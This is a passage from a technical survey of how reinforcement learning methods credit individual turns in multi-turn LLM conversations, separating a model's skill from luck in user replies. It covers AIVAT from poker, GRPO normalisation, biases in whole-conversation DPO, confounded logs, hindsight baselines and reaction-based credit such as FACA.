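In a million hands of no-limit Texas hold'em between two copies of the same program, AIVAT cut the standard deviation from 26.0 chips to 8.1, a reduction of 68%. An evaluator then needs about a tenth as many hands for the same precision. MIVAT, an earlier method that corrects only for the cards, achieved 18%. The rest of AIVAT's reduction came from averaging over the other private cards the player might have held and from also correcting for the player's own randomised decisions. In Leduc hold'em, a much smaller game, the reduction was 99.8%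 with nearly perfect value estimates, but it fell to between 48% and 75% when one of the players followed a strategy that the value function did not fit.

AIVAT corrects for the player's own decisions, which makes sense only because it estimates the value of a whole strategy. In the identity, it subtracts both the advantages and the luck, which is meant to leave V(h₁). Crediting single turns requires keeping the advantages and subtracting only the luck, so the threefold gain in poker overstates what this narrower correction would achieve.

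In practice, AIVAT has made evaluations of strategies much more precise. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) reports a match of 44,852 games between the program DeepStack and 33 professional players. DeepStack's raw winnings were 492 ± 220 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per game, while the AIVAT estimate was 486 ± 40. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) examined 71,439 hands played by 15 configurations of language-model agents and found that AIVAT cut the variance by a median factor of 54. The number of hands needed for a fixed precision fell by a median factor of 74 under an approximate stopping rule, but by only 1.37 under a far more conservative one.

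### When the value function is poor or comes too late

The correction is unbiased for any value function, but tuning that function on the same data it corrects can produce badly wrong results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) tuned a value function on the 10,000 published hands that the program Pluribus played against professionals, making the corrected results for those hands vary as little as possible. All 14 players then appeared to have won more than 2 big blinds per hand, even though one player's gain is another's loss. Poker players regard even 0.1 big blinds per hand as immense. By tuning value functions for the purpose, Kim and Sandholm could also get overwhelmingly statistically significant results that each player had won, and equally significant results that the same player had lost.

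This is consistent with the proof, which covers only value functions chosen without knowledge of the data. If an analyst tunes the function on the hands being evaluated, the corrections depend on those hands and may no longer average zero. Kim and Sandholm conclude that evaluators must fix the value function beforehand. The AV-AIVAT procedure of Li and colleagues relaxes this slightly by letting evaluators keep updating the function during a match, but only with data from earlier hands. They must also decide whether to correct for an event before anyone sees its outcome.

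A weak value function can add noise even when it is tested on data it was not trained on. When Kim and Sandholm trained one on 1,000 hands at a time and tested it on others, the standard error of Pluribus's win rate was 99, compared with 88 for the raw results. Giving less weight to hands where the value function was uncertain reduced the standard error to 75, but could introduce a small bias. The original evaluation of Pluribus had used AIVAT with the program's own action probabilities and better value estimates. It reached a standard error of 25 and turned a raw loss of 70 into a corrected gain of 48. A developer who corrects conversations for luck would also have weak value estimates for unusual histories, because there is little data on them.

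### Luck relative to what?

The luck attributed to a user's reply depends on which model continues the conversation. In the running example, an impatient reply to the clarifying question lowers the expected result by 0.2. Suppose the model later learns to handle impatient users better, so that its success rate with them after asking rises from 50% to 80%. The action value of asking rises to 0.85, and the same reply now lowers the expected result by only 0.05. Three quarters of the earlier bad luck came from a weakness of the model. The identity doesn't show this, because it measures each turn against the policy's own average. If a model always handles refusals badly, its advantage is zero when it does so again, and the identity attributes the loss to the user's reply.

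Luck also depends on what counts as known at the start. If the system had notes from earlier chats that gave away the user's temperament, the starting value would be 0.85 for a patient user and 0.35 for an impatient one. The two conversations compared above would then split differently:

- "Answer, patient, success" becomes 1 = 0.85 − 0.05 + 0 + 0.2.
- "Ask, impatient, failure" becomes 0 = 0.35 + 0.15 + 0 − 0.5.

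The user's temperament now counts toward the starting value instead of luck, and the credit for the model's turn has changed too. Both splits are correct. Asking is worth +0.05 with patient users and +0.15 with impatient ones, which averages to the +0.1 that a model without the notes should use. Some baselines also use events from after the turn, which is risky because the turn may have caused them.

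### Users have no published odds

AIVAT corrects for luck in the cards and in a program's own choices, because the probabilities of both are known. It doesn't correct for an unknown opponent's decisions, whose probabilities are unknown. In a conversation, the user plays the opponent's role. One could still train networks to predict the outcome before and after a user's reply, and count the difference as luck. But without the reply probabilities, this difference is not guaranteed to average zero, so errors in the networks can bias the credit rather than only add noise.

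When the user is simulated, the developer can correct for the luck of a particular reply by having the simulator answer the same message several times, averaging the value function over those replies, and subtracting the value of the reply that occurred in the conversation. Even with only a few extra replies, the correction is unbiased if they come from the same distribution as the original. If the simulator has a hidden persona, such as a user instructed to be impatient, resampling replies under that persona corrects for the user's choice of words but not for their temperament. To correct for temperament as well, the developer must also redraw the persona, in proportion to how well each persona fits the conversation so far.

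The resulting estimate of luck depends on the simulator's odds. *UserProxyBench* (2026) ran the same GPT-5.5 agent with different simulated users and found mean rewards from 0.644 to 0.796. A success is therefore 0.36 above expectation with one simulator and 0.20 above it with another. Simulators that agree on average reward can still behave differently. On telecom tasks, two simulators gave the agent an identical 0.947 but scored 0.474 and 0.737 on the benchmark's own measure of user behaviour. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which varied the simulated user while keeping GPT-4o as the agent, reports that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people and that their miscalibration varies with task difficulty. Using a simulator's odds to correct real conversations would repeat the analyst's mistake with the 70% of patient users, and the error might differ between easy and hard tasks.

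No published work appears to apply these luck corrections to dialogue with users, real or simulated. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) uses control variates for a different purpose, combining a language model's judgements with human ones to estimate how often one system beats another. This saves a fraction ρ² of the human annotations, where ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of judgement, but it does not correct for chance in how a user replied.

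The most closely related method estimates only the skill part. In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) compare a model after reinforcement learning with the reference model it started from. They prove that if training has reached its optimum, an action's advantage equals a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for that action, even when the environment responds at random. (The advantage here includes the penalty for straying from the reference model.) Adding or averaging these scaled log ratios scores an attempt without any term for what the user did.

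On airline tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, Oh and colleagues used such scores to choose one of eight attempts. With a small Gemma model, the chosen attempts succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 34.5% for an average attempt. With a Qwen model, the figures were 72% and 64.8%. These results are useful evidence that the scores reflect real differences between attempts. However, Oh and colleagues chose how to combine the scores separately for each task, and they concede that nobody can readily verify whether a public model is close to its training optimum.

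A smaller experiment by Oh and colleagues shows the limits of a skill-only score. They trained a model on two puzzle games and used the score to pick one of 128 attempts from each of 64 starting positions. In Sokoban, where the result of every move is certain, selecting by the score based on the true reference model yielded a successful attempt every time. In FrozenLake, where the intended move works only 80% of the time, this method beat random selection but fell far short of a perfect success rate. They attribute the gap to the random movement, which can make an attempt fail even when it contains the best choices.

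## When random user replies only add noise, and when they bias the comparison

Luck in user replies should be harmless in the long run if it averages to zero. The user can influence the model's choice only through the conversation history, so a hidden bad mood may spoil a conversation, but it can't also have made the model ask a question. Without such a common cause there is no confounding, and the association between a message and the outcome matches the message's effect. On this argument, the average update is correct, and a developer can reduce the noise by running more conversations.

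The algebra bears this out. Take the policy-gradient term for one turn, R × ∇ log π(mₜ | hₜ), and split R into starting value, skill and luck. Everything that preceded the model's choice of mₜ drops out of the average, because ∇ log π averages zero over the model's possible choices at any given history. Later skill and luck drop out as well, because they average zero whatever the model chose. One term remains:

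E[R × ∇ log π(mₜ | hₜ)] = E[A(hₜ, mₜ) × ∇ log π(mₜ | hₜ)].

In the running example, GRPO's multipliers of +0.4 and −0.6 average out to the true advantages, which are +0.1 for conversations that open with the question and −0.1 for those that open with an immediate answer.

A small sample can still give the wrong result. The immediate answer comes out ahead in 17% of groups with four conversations of each kind, and in about 2% of groups with forty of each.

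### What the argument takes for granted

The conversations must come from the policy under training, and users must not know or cause anything outside the history that affects the model's choice. Training against a simulator can meet this condition. Phan and colleagues, for example, freeze their user simulator before training the agent. They use the simulator's private thoughts to write coaching notes that supervise the agent, but the policy that generates the conversations sees only the public history.

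The algorithm must also leave the outcome unchanged except for subtracting a baseline. The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *SocialRL* (2026), a paper on training models for social interaction, proves that in a large group this division changes only the size of the update, not its direction, and that the remaining bias shrinks in proportion to one over the group size.

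In forecasting, however, *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's scores makes models overconfident when they predict uncertain events, while GRPO without the division is approximately unbiased. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that the division gives some possible outcomes of an event more weight than others unless the scores have the same spread under each outcome, so its method for training forecasting agents omits it. Every attempt in a group predicts the same event, so the randomness in that event's outcome affects the whole group, and a larger group doesn't average it out.

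Conversations have the same structure if every conversation in a group gets the same simulated user. Suppose, departing from the running example, that asking succeeds with 90% of patient users and 60% of impatient ones, while answering immediately succeeds with 98% and 46%. Asking is better on average, by 75% to 72%. But if the policy currently asks half the time, a group with a patient user contains few failures, so its standard deviation is only 0.24, against 0.50 for a group with an impatient user. Dividing asking's advantage by the group's standard deviation changes it from −0.08 to −0.34 for patient users and from +0.14 to +0.28 for impatient ones. The average advantage is now negative, so the policy will learn to answer immediately.

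Finally, an update can be right on average and still be too noisy to learn from, though the argument assumes that more data can make up for noise. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) trained agents only on comparisons and deliberately corrupted some of the labels. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random halves the average update without changing its direction, but on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, it cut the final return from 262 to 70. When the errors were mostly confined to near-ties, the return was 258. Random flips also did no harm once Yu subtracted a trained prediction of each comparison, based only on the situations the two attempts were in.

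### Hidden traits in logged conversations

Many developers train on records of conversations that an earlier model had with real users. Change one detail of the running example, so that the opening message now reveals whether the user is patient. The earlier model asked its question of 80% of impatient users and 20% of patient ones. That was a sensible habit, since asking raises the success rate by 0.3 with impatient users and by only 0.1 with patient ones. A log of 1,000 conversations would look like this:

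| User | First model turn | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Ask | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Patient | Answer | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| Impatient | Ask | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Impatient | Answer | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All | Ask | 500 | 290 | 58% |
| All | Answer | 500 | 340 | 68% |

Asking is better for both kinds of user but looks worse overall because the model mostly asked users who were hard to help. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Logging a million conversations would make the two overall percentages more precise but would not remove the bias.

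The bias that Fresh and Shin describe arises here because the two messages mostly followed different histories, and the trait that shaped those histories also affects the outcome. The effect is +0.2. The bias is −0.3 because users who got the question succeed with it 12 points less often than users in general would, while users who got the immediate answer succeed with it 18 points more often.

An analyst who compares only conversations with the same opening message avoids the error. The policy gradient on fresh conversations does this automatically, even if the policy has the same 80/20 habit, because it compares each message with others the model could have sent after the same history. This comparison is harder in a log because histories rarely match exactly, so the method in *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) groups turns by the agent's written description of the state. A description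 that records the fault but not the customer's tone would reintroduce the confounding. A language model trained as a judge can detect tone in unfamiliar wording, so it may correct for temperament without exact matches, but only if the temperament shows in the text.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe a similar problem in single-reply preference data. When users write the prompts and then judge the replies, the same trait can influence both. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive replies full of jargon and also like jargon. A reward model may then score jargon highly for people in general. Randomly assigning prompts to judges would break the link between a judge's traits and the prompt. In a conversation, users write something new at every turn, so their traits have more chances to affect the model's replies.

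Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which some labellers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, each on their own kind of prompt. They trained three reward models that received the labeller's objective as an input, then tested them on the swapped combinations, such as a helpfulness judgement of a prompt meant to elicit harm. When the training data contained no swapped combinations, all three models scored just below 55%, where guessing gives 50%. Adding more swapped combinations to the training data raised accuracy. Since the models had each labeller's objective, the experiment mainly demonstrates the effect of a lack of overlap, meaning that certain kinds of people never judged certain kinds of text. More data with the same gap would not have helped. Real logs usually lack the objective too, which makes the problem worse.

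A developer can carry these errors into new training without noticing. If training on a confounded log led a reward model to penalize clarifying questions, a policy trained on new conversations with that reward model will learn to avoid asking them.

### What whole-conversation DPO fits

DPO in its basic form also works from recorded conversations, and the users' luck can bias it even when nothing is confounded. Its derivation starts from a policy that maximises the average outcome minus a penalty, β log(π(m | h) / π₀(m | h)) for each turn, for straying from the starting model π₀. This penalty calls for adjusted values. Let Q*(h, m) be the expected outcome after message m, less the penalties still to come, when the best policy π* writes the rest. It equals the average of V* over the user's possible replies, or the average of R after the last turn. The value of a history is then

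V*(h) = β log Σₘ π₀(m | h) × exp(Q*(h, m) / β),

and the best policy is

π*(m | h) = π₀(m | h) × exp((Q*(h, m) − V*(h)) / β).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

β log(π*(m | h) / π₀(m | h)) = Q*(h, m) − V*(h).

The right-hand side is the advantage in its penalised form. Adding up these terms over a whole conversation and filling in the user's replies, as in the identity for skill and luck, gives

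β Σₜ log(π*(mₜ | hₜ) / π₀(mₜ | hₜ)) = R − V*(h₁) − Σₜ L*ₜ,

where L*ₜ = V*(hₜ₊₁) − Q*(hₜ, mₜ), with R in place of V* after the last turn.

Two conversations with the same opening have the same V*(h₁), so that term cancels when we compare them. The luck terms don't cancel, but DPO leaves them out and treats the difference between the two summed log-ratios as the whole difference in outcome. When a conversation wins because its user was cooperative, DPO can fit that win only by making the model's turns more probable.

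In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), Xiong, Shi and colleagues derive this equation for models that solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. The same code after the same history produces the same output, so the luck term is zero and the loss is valid. They warn that the loss is biased and cannot lead to the optimal policy in chats where a person or another language model writes the replies. They propose training a value network to estimate the luck and subtracting that estimate as a margin inside the loss, but leave this to future research. Their method raised a small Gemma model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 46.1% to 51.2%, but this is evidence only for the deterministic case.

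The errors may not cancel over many pairs, even though they do in the policy gradient. In the support chats, for example, suppose that customers who answer the model's question always leave satisfied and customers who refuse always leave angry, whatever the model writes next. After a refusal, the starting model sends its general list 90% of the time and offers a phone call 10% of the time. Neither reply affects how the customer leaves, so the best policy under the penalty is to change nothing.

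We now train the model with DPO on any number of pairs, each with a cooperative customer's chat as the winner and a refusing customer's chat as the loser. With β = 0.1, the unchanged policy has an average loss of 0.693. Swapping the two frequencies after a refusal, so that the model offers a phone call 90% of the time, lowers the average loss to 0.611. The general list appears in 90% of the losing chats, and making it rare lowers the loss on those pairs. The loss rises on the other 10%, but not by enough to offset this.

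The pushes on the two messages cancel on average at the first step of training, when the policy still equals π₀, the model that generated the pairs. They stop cancelling as the policy moves away from π₀. Drawing new pairs from the current policy at every step would remove this particular distortion, but collecting more pairs from π₀ would not.

### Attempts to adapt DPO to several turns

*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) changes the penalty instead. In ordinary DPO, every history has its own normalising term, and these terms don't cancel between conversations that took different paths. The paper's method, DMPO, penalises changes in how often the policy visits each combination of history and message. A single constant then normalises all the combinations, and an adjustment for conversation length removes that constant. The users'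 reply probabilities also cancel, because they are the same for both policies. The result is the DPO loss with a weight on each turn that falls as the conversation goes on. With a discount factor of 0.5 and two model turns, the second turn counts a third as much as the first.

The derivation assumes that a policy could produce any pattern of visits. If the customers from the last example split evenly between cooperating and refusing, and β = 1, the ideal pattern has 2.7 times as many cooperative histories as refusals, but the model cannot produce that ratio. Shi and colleagues concede that the ideal may be infeasible, because every new history includes feedback from the environment. They add that in general no loss function can rigorously optimise the objective in changing multi-turn environments, and they offer DMPO as a good approximation. The falling weights do limit how much earlier replies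 affect the credit a late turn receives, but they apply equally to lucky and unlucky replies.

Other extensions of DPO apply to settings with little or no randomness. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) defines its version for decision processes in which each action has one fixed consequence. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) applies DMPO to command-line agents, pairing a higher-scoring attempt with a lower-scoring one from the same environment. Randomness matters less there than in conversation because most commands return the same output each time.

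In *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) write the optimum as a reweighting of whole attempts, including tool outputs, as though the policy could choose what its tools return. They build their pairs from the current policy, which avoids stale pairs. They also object that whole-attempt DPO gives every step the same supervision, so they match similar steps across the two attempts and compare those. But the final scores still determine which attempt's steps are preferred, so a step can be rejected because of a bad tool result that came after it.

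Because the summed log-ratios in the equation equal the summed advantages, whole-conversation DPO would suit labels from a judge who compared only the quality of the model's choices. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested a related idea by learning reward functions from simulated preferences in 40 small delivery tasks, where entering a risky cell led to a good or a bad payoff with equal probability. Reward functions learned from preferences based on regret, which measures how far decisions fell short of the best available, led to near-optimal behaviour in all 40 tasks. Those learned from preferences based on the rewards actually collected did so in 30 tasks and failed in the ten with the largest prize.

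### Asking a model to repeat its successes

A simpler way to learn from records is to imitate what preceded good results. Return-conditioned methods, such as the well-known Decision Transformer, train a model to predict the next action from the situation and the total reward that followed. The developer then enters a high target reward, and the model produces the actions that usually went with it.

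*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how imitating the episodes that reached a target reward fails when outcomes are random. In one example, the recorded agent chose equally often among three actions. The first always gave a reward of 1. The second was a gamble that gave 1 half the time and a large loss otherwise, averaging −2.5. The third never gave 1. The gamble therefore produced a third of the episodes that ended with a reward of 1, so a model trained to imitate those episodes will gamble a third of the time and average −0.17. Unlimited data wouldn't change this, because selecting the episodes with a reward of 1 removes every losing gamble.

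In the running example, when the model asks half the time, 58% of the successful conversations began with the question (0.35 out of 0.60). A model that imitates successes will therefore ask 58% of the time, although it should always ask. The error is milder than in the gambling example, and repeating the procedure on fresh conversations would gradually correct it.

Paster and colleagues prove that a return-conditioned policy can reliably reach a target only if knowing that an episode reached it gives no information about the environment's luck. Their method, ESPER, sorts episodes into clusters that carry no information about luck and replaces each episode's reward with its cluster's average. In the game 2048, ESPER scored 0.81 of the maximum, against 0.57 for ordinary return conditioning and 0.70 for a strong value-based method. They list conversation among the random tasks where ordinary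 return conditioning is likely to perform poorly, but they did not test ESPER on conversation.

DPO at least uses the losing conversations too, but it still relies on the assumption that a good result is evidence for the choices that preceded it, in proportion to how good the result was.

### Winning more often with a lower average

Even fresh, unconfounded comparisons can favour a message with a worse average outcome when outcomes come in degrees. Suppose a cautious first message always leads to a partial repair worth 0.6, while a bold guess leads to a complete repair worth 1 in 55% of conversations and to nothing in the rest. The guess wins 55% of comparisons, but its average outcome is 0.55. This can't happen to a first message if outcomes are only success or failure and each conversation has an independently drawn user, because the message's win rate minus its loss rate then equals the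 difference in success rates.

Yu gives a more extreme example, a choice between a certain 0 and a gamble that returns 1 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise. The gamble wins 90% of comparisons but averages −1.1. Yu proves that learning from comparisons maximises wins of this kind, and that it ranks actions by their true values when the environment is deterministic and the policy's later choices are fixed. Randomness in the policy alone can disturb the ranking slightly. In 300 randomly generated deterministic environments with fully random policies, 2.1% of action pairs were ranked in the wrong order.

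Standardised scores can fail in the same way. In Yu's experiments, GRPO with division by the standard deviation chose the gamble that loses on average in all 20 runs, and only the version without that division chose the sure 0. In a group with two attempts of each kind, both gambles pay off 81% of the time. The standard deviation is then small, so the gamble gets a large advantage. When a gamble fails, the loss of 20 inflates the standard deviation, which reduces the loss's effect on the update. On average, the gamble's standardised score is 1.4 higher than that of the sure 0, while its raw score is 1.1 lower. The large groups in the proof from *SocialRL* would avoid this, because their standard deviation barely varies.

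A serious reply is that being preferred may itself be the goal. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) ask which measures of a model respect both the recorded preferences and how often the model produces each output. They prove that only win rates qualify, including versions that first apply an increasing function to each preference probability. Average reward is one of these if the Bradley–Terry model holds, but real preferences need not follow that model. On this view, the complaint about the bold guess relies on the values 0.6 and 1, which were not observed in any comparison.

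The reply is right about what comparisons alone can establish, but it doesn't justify whole-conversation DPO, because Zhang and Ranganath also prove that improving the DPO loss need not improve the win rate. It also doesn't settle what users would want. A judge who compares two finished conversations already knows whether the guess worked. Customers must choose before they know, and may well prefer the certain partial repair. Every customer could prefer it even though the guess wins 55% of the comparisons.

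How much this matters depends on the spread of outcomes. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies the gap between satisfying preferences and delivering a high average benefit to users, and proves that Nash learning from human feedback, the family that includes MTPO, has the best possible worst-case guarantee. Wins and averages nearly agreed in the Car Dealer game, where MTPO did almost as well as training on the sale price. They are more likely to differ in a support chat where a risky instruction usually saves time but occasionally erases a customer's files. Yu warns that comparisons alone will give too little weight to such rare, large losses.

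## The user's next reply: something to correct for, or evidence about the model's turn

Comparing only conversations in which the user gave the same reply removes the effect of luck in that reply. It also removes any effect the model's message had on the reply, which may be the whole value of a clarifying question.

Suppose a support model lacks one detail, such as which devices are losing their connection. If the model asks, the user supplies the detail 80% of the time. If it answers at once, the user volunteers the detail 30% of the time. The conversation then succeeds with probability 0.8 if the model has the detail and 0.3 if it doesn't, however it began. In 100 conversations of each kind, the expected successes are:

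| First model turn | User supplies the detail | User does not | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 64 of 80 (80%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 70 of 100 |
| Answer | 24 of 30 (80%) | 21 of 70 (30%) | 45 of 100 |

Asking is better by 0.25, but the success rates within each of the two middle columns are identical. An analyst who matched conversations on the user's reply would conclude that asking had no effect, even though it moved half of all conversations into the column with the higher success rate.

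In the running example, it was sound to compare patient users with other patient users. Each user's temperament was fixed before the model wrote anything, so no message could change which group a user was in.

Matching on the reply can even reverse the result. Suppose patient users always supply the detail, while impatient ones supply it only when asked. Conversations with the detail succeed 90% of the time for patient users and 70% for impatient ones, and conversations without it succeed 30% of the time. If half the users are patient, asking succeeds 80% of the time and answering without asking succeeds 60%. But among conversations where the user supplied the detail, answering succeeds 90% of the time and asking only 80%, because everyone who volunteered the detail was patient.

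A training algorithm makes the same mistake if it credits a message m with the outcome minus V(h, m, u), the value of the history after the reply u. In the first example, this difference averages zero for both messages, so the model learns nothing about whether to ask. V(h, m, u) is the right baseline for the model's next turn, when the reply is already part of the history.

Subtracting the luck term, V(h, m, u) − Q(h, m), avoids the mistake. A supplied detail counts as 0.10 of good luck after a question (0.80 − 0.70) and 0.35 after an immediate answer (0.80 − 0.45). Since luck averages zero after either message, subtracting it doesn't change the average difference of 0.25 between the question and the immediate answer.

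### What a baseline may contain

Subtracting a baseline b leaves the average update unchanged when, given the history h, b carries no information about the model's message m. This is because b can then be held fixed while ∇ log π(m | h) is averaged over the model's possible messages, and that average is zero. The baseline doesn't have to be known when the model writes its message.

Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, use this to prove that a baseline can include outside inputs, even future ones, if they are independent of the action given the observation. In their main example, an agent sends arriving jobs to one of two servers. A burst of large jobs can follow a good decision and make it look bad. A baseline that used the actual sequence of arrivals cut the variance of the policy gradient by a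 factor of 50 and raised test reward by 33%. For simulated robots coping with random wind, floating tiles or a moving target, such baselines improved test reward by between 25% and a factor of three.

Mao and colleagues learn these baselines by repeating the same input sequence in several episodes. One version adapts the baseline for each half of the episodes using the other half. This keeps an episode's actions from affecting its own baseline through its result.

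In a simulated conversation, the user's persona and fixed goal qualify if the developer draws them beforehand and the model learns about them only from the history. They also qualify for later turns, since the model's choice still depends on them only through what the user has said. A network failure halfway through the support chat qualifies too, even though it happens after the model's first message. The user's reply to that message does not qualify, and neither does a mood that the simulator updates after each message or a change of mind that the model's suggestion may have prompted.

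In the running example, using separate baselines of 0.85 for patient users and 0.35 for impatient ones, instead of 0.6 for everyone, lowers the average squared multiplier from 0.24 to 0.18. This reduction is modest compared with the load-balancing result because most of the variance comes from later in the conversation.

### Using later events without giving away the message

Some of what a reply reveals was already true before the model wrote its message. For example, the second support customer had already spent an hour on hold. A baseline could use that fact if an algorithm could separate it from the customer's complaint about being asked a question. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to separate information in this way.

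They illustrate this with Alice, who is learning soccer and joins a game with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her team wins because her teammate Megan is very good. The ordinary policy gradient would reinforce Alice's mistakes. A standard baseline doesn't help much, because Alice could not have known Megan's strength and would have given her team a 50% chance of winning. A baseline that uses Megan's strength in hindsight is close to 1, so Alice gets almost no credit for the win. Using Megan's strength is legitimate because Alice's actions did not affect it.

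In the notation used here, the method computes a summary Φ of the whole episode and multiplies the gradient term by

R − V(h, Φ),

where Φ must be independent of m given h. Mesnard and colleagues prove that the update is then unbiased and that the average squared multiplier is no larger than with the ordinary baseline V(h). One network produces Φ, a second predicts the outcome from h and Φ, and a third tries to guess the action from the same two inputs. Training rewards the first network for making the outcome predictable and penalises it by

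Σₘ π(m | h) × [log π(m | h) − log P(m | h, Φ)],

which is zero only when Φ gives no clue to the action. P is the third network's guess.

They also give a formula for information that does depend on the action. It multiplies the baseline by π(m | h) / P(m | h, Φ), the ratio of the action's probability before seeing Φ to its probability after. Suppose Φ is the reply in the missing-detail example, and the model asks half the time. If the user supplies the detail, the probability that the model asked is 73%, so the baseline for asking falls from 0.8 to 0.55. If the detail is missing, the probability is only 22%, so the baseline rises from 0.3 to 0.675. Averaged over replies, asking earns +0.125 and answering −0.125, which are the true advantages. But the average squared difference between reward and baseline is 0.29, compared with 0.24 for a baseline that ignores the reply, so the developer would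 do better to ignore it here.

The main experiments test the version with an independent Φ. In the simplest, an agent sees a number from −10 to 10 and should pick the same number. Random noise shifts its reward, and a feedback signal mixes that noise with the number and the agent's choice. As the noise grew, the ordinary policy gradient did much worse, while the hindsight method's performance barely changed. With very little noise, however, the hindsight method lost performance because Φ still contained traces of the action, and the agent attributed part of its reward to chance. Weakening the independence penalty made performance far worse. If Φ fully reveals the action, the estimated advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing, which Mesnard and colleagues compare to learned helplessness.

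In a harder task, the agent must pick up a key in one room, collect apples in a second and open a door in a third. The door is worth 1 point, while each apple is worth either 1 or 10, depending on the episode. A standard actor-critic algorithm with an ordinary value baseline needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door. The hindsight method learned much faster. In another task that interleaved several small problems in each episode, the hindsight method solved both the high-reward and the low-reward problems in under 500 million steps, while the actor-critic still hadn't learned the low-reward ones after 2 billion.

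None of these tasks involves language, where the separation is harder. A reply such as "only the laptop" describes the user's circumstances and also reveals that the model asked a question. If Φ keeps some of the information about the question, the baseline will treat part of the question's effect as luck. Mesnard and colleagues warn that inaccurate classifiers will cause this kind of bias.

### Rewarding a turn for the reply it drew

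The part of the reply that depends on the message is also the earliest evidence of what the message achieved. If the true values were known, an algorithm could credit a turn with the change in expected outcome across the exchange:

V(h, m, u) − V(h).

This credit is the turn's advantage plus the effect of chance in the user's reply, so it is noisy in one conversation but correct on average. In the missing-detail example, V(h) is 0.575, so a reply that supplies the detail gives the preceding turn a credit of +0.225, and one that omits it gives −0.275. The average credit is +0.125 for asking and −0.125 for answering, which matches their advantages. The average squared credit is only 0.06 because events after the reply don't affect the credit.

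In practice the values have to be learned, and errors in them bias the credit. In experiments with small models, *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* found that training with a learned value network worked better than giving every turn the whole outcome for document writing, but worse for medical consultations. Several recent methods therefore use a simpler signal.

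Feedback-aware credit assignment (FACA), which Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, introduce, uses a label for the user's reaction. Its unit of credit is everything the agent does between two user messages, including any use of tools. The agent attempts each task several times with a simulated user. Along with each message, the simulator writes a private label for what it is doing, which the agent never sees. FACA converts the label into a score f for the agent's preceding segment:

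| Simulator's label | f |
|---|---|
| Confirms a proposal, closes the conversation or reveals a requested fact | +1 |
| Stays vague, or the label is invalid | 0 |
| Asks for clarification, challenges a solution or changes its mind | −1 |

FACA then subtracts from f the mean of the scores at the same position across the group's conversations and divides by their standard deviation. It adds half of the result to the usual GRPO advantage, which is based on whether the task succeeded. If six of eight conversations get +1 at the second position and two get −1, this raises the advantage by 0.29 in the six and lowers it by 0.87 in the two.

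Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, three times each, and tested them on nine customer-service domains from τ-bench and its successors. With FACA, the smaller model's average success rate was 40.57%, which was 5.91 percentage points higher than with training on outcomes alone. The larger model's was 52.73%, an improvement of 10.22 points. Part of the benefit may come from groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, which made up 39% of groups for the smaller model and 31% for the larger. GRPO gets no training signal from outcomes in these groups because the outcomes are all the same.

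Further runs with the 8-billion-parameter model tested whether the content and timing of the reactions mattered. Each row shows a single run, and the last column averages the two Telecom domains.

| Reaction credit | Nine domains | Telecom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.70% | 30.26% |
| As labelled | 39.37% | 47.37% |
| Polarity randomised | 32.66% | 26.32% |
| Shifted by one segment | 33.92% | 29.39% |
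| Sign reversed | 15.08% | 17.11% |

When the polarity is randomised, different turns still get different credit, but that credit no longer depends on how the user reacted. The gain disappears, so varying the credit from turn to turn was not enough to produce it.

With the 14-billion-parameter model, nearly all of the improvement came from the two Telecom domains, where success rose from 26.3% to 83.6% and from 50.6% to 82.7%. The other seven domains gained less than half a point on average. In Telecom, users change settings on their own phones and report what happened, so a reply often states the direct result of the agent's instruction. In the other domains, more of the work happens in databases that the user can't see. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this difference explains the uneven gains. The missing-detail example fits this explanation, in which a reply is good evidence when the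 message affects success mainly through that reply.

After the first segment, conversations at the same position usually have different histories, so FACA's comparisons are only approximate. An agent that has already fixed most of the problem may get an easy confirmation from the user, which FACA credits to the agent's latest message.

Implicit turn-wise policy optimization (ITPO), the method of *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, doesn't score the reply at all. It trains a second language model, π_φ, and defines the reward of a turn as

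r(h, m) = β × log(π_φ(m | h) / π₀(m | h)).

Training adjusts π_φ so that the sum of these rewards, passed through the logistic function, predicts the outcome of the conversation. The user's reply is used only as part of the history, so a friendly reply does not by itself add to the preceding turn's reward. A normalised version of ITPO divides the outcome among the turns in proportion to exp(r / η), where r is a turn's reward and a larger η makes the shares more even. If three turns have rewards of 1, 0 and 0 and η is 1, they receive 58%, 21% and 21% of the outcome.

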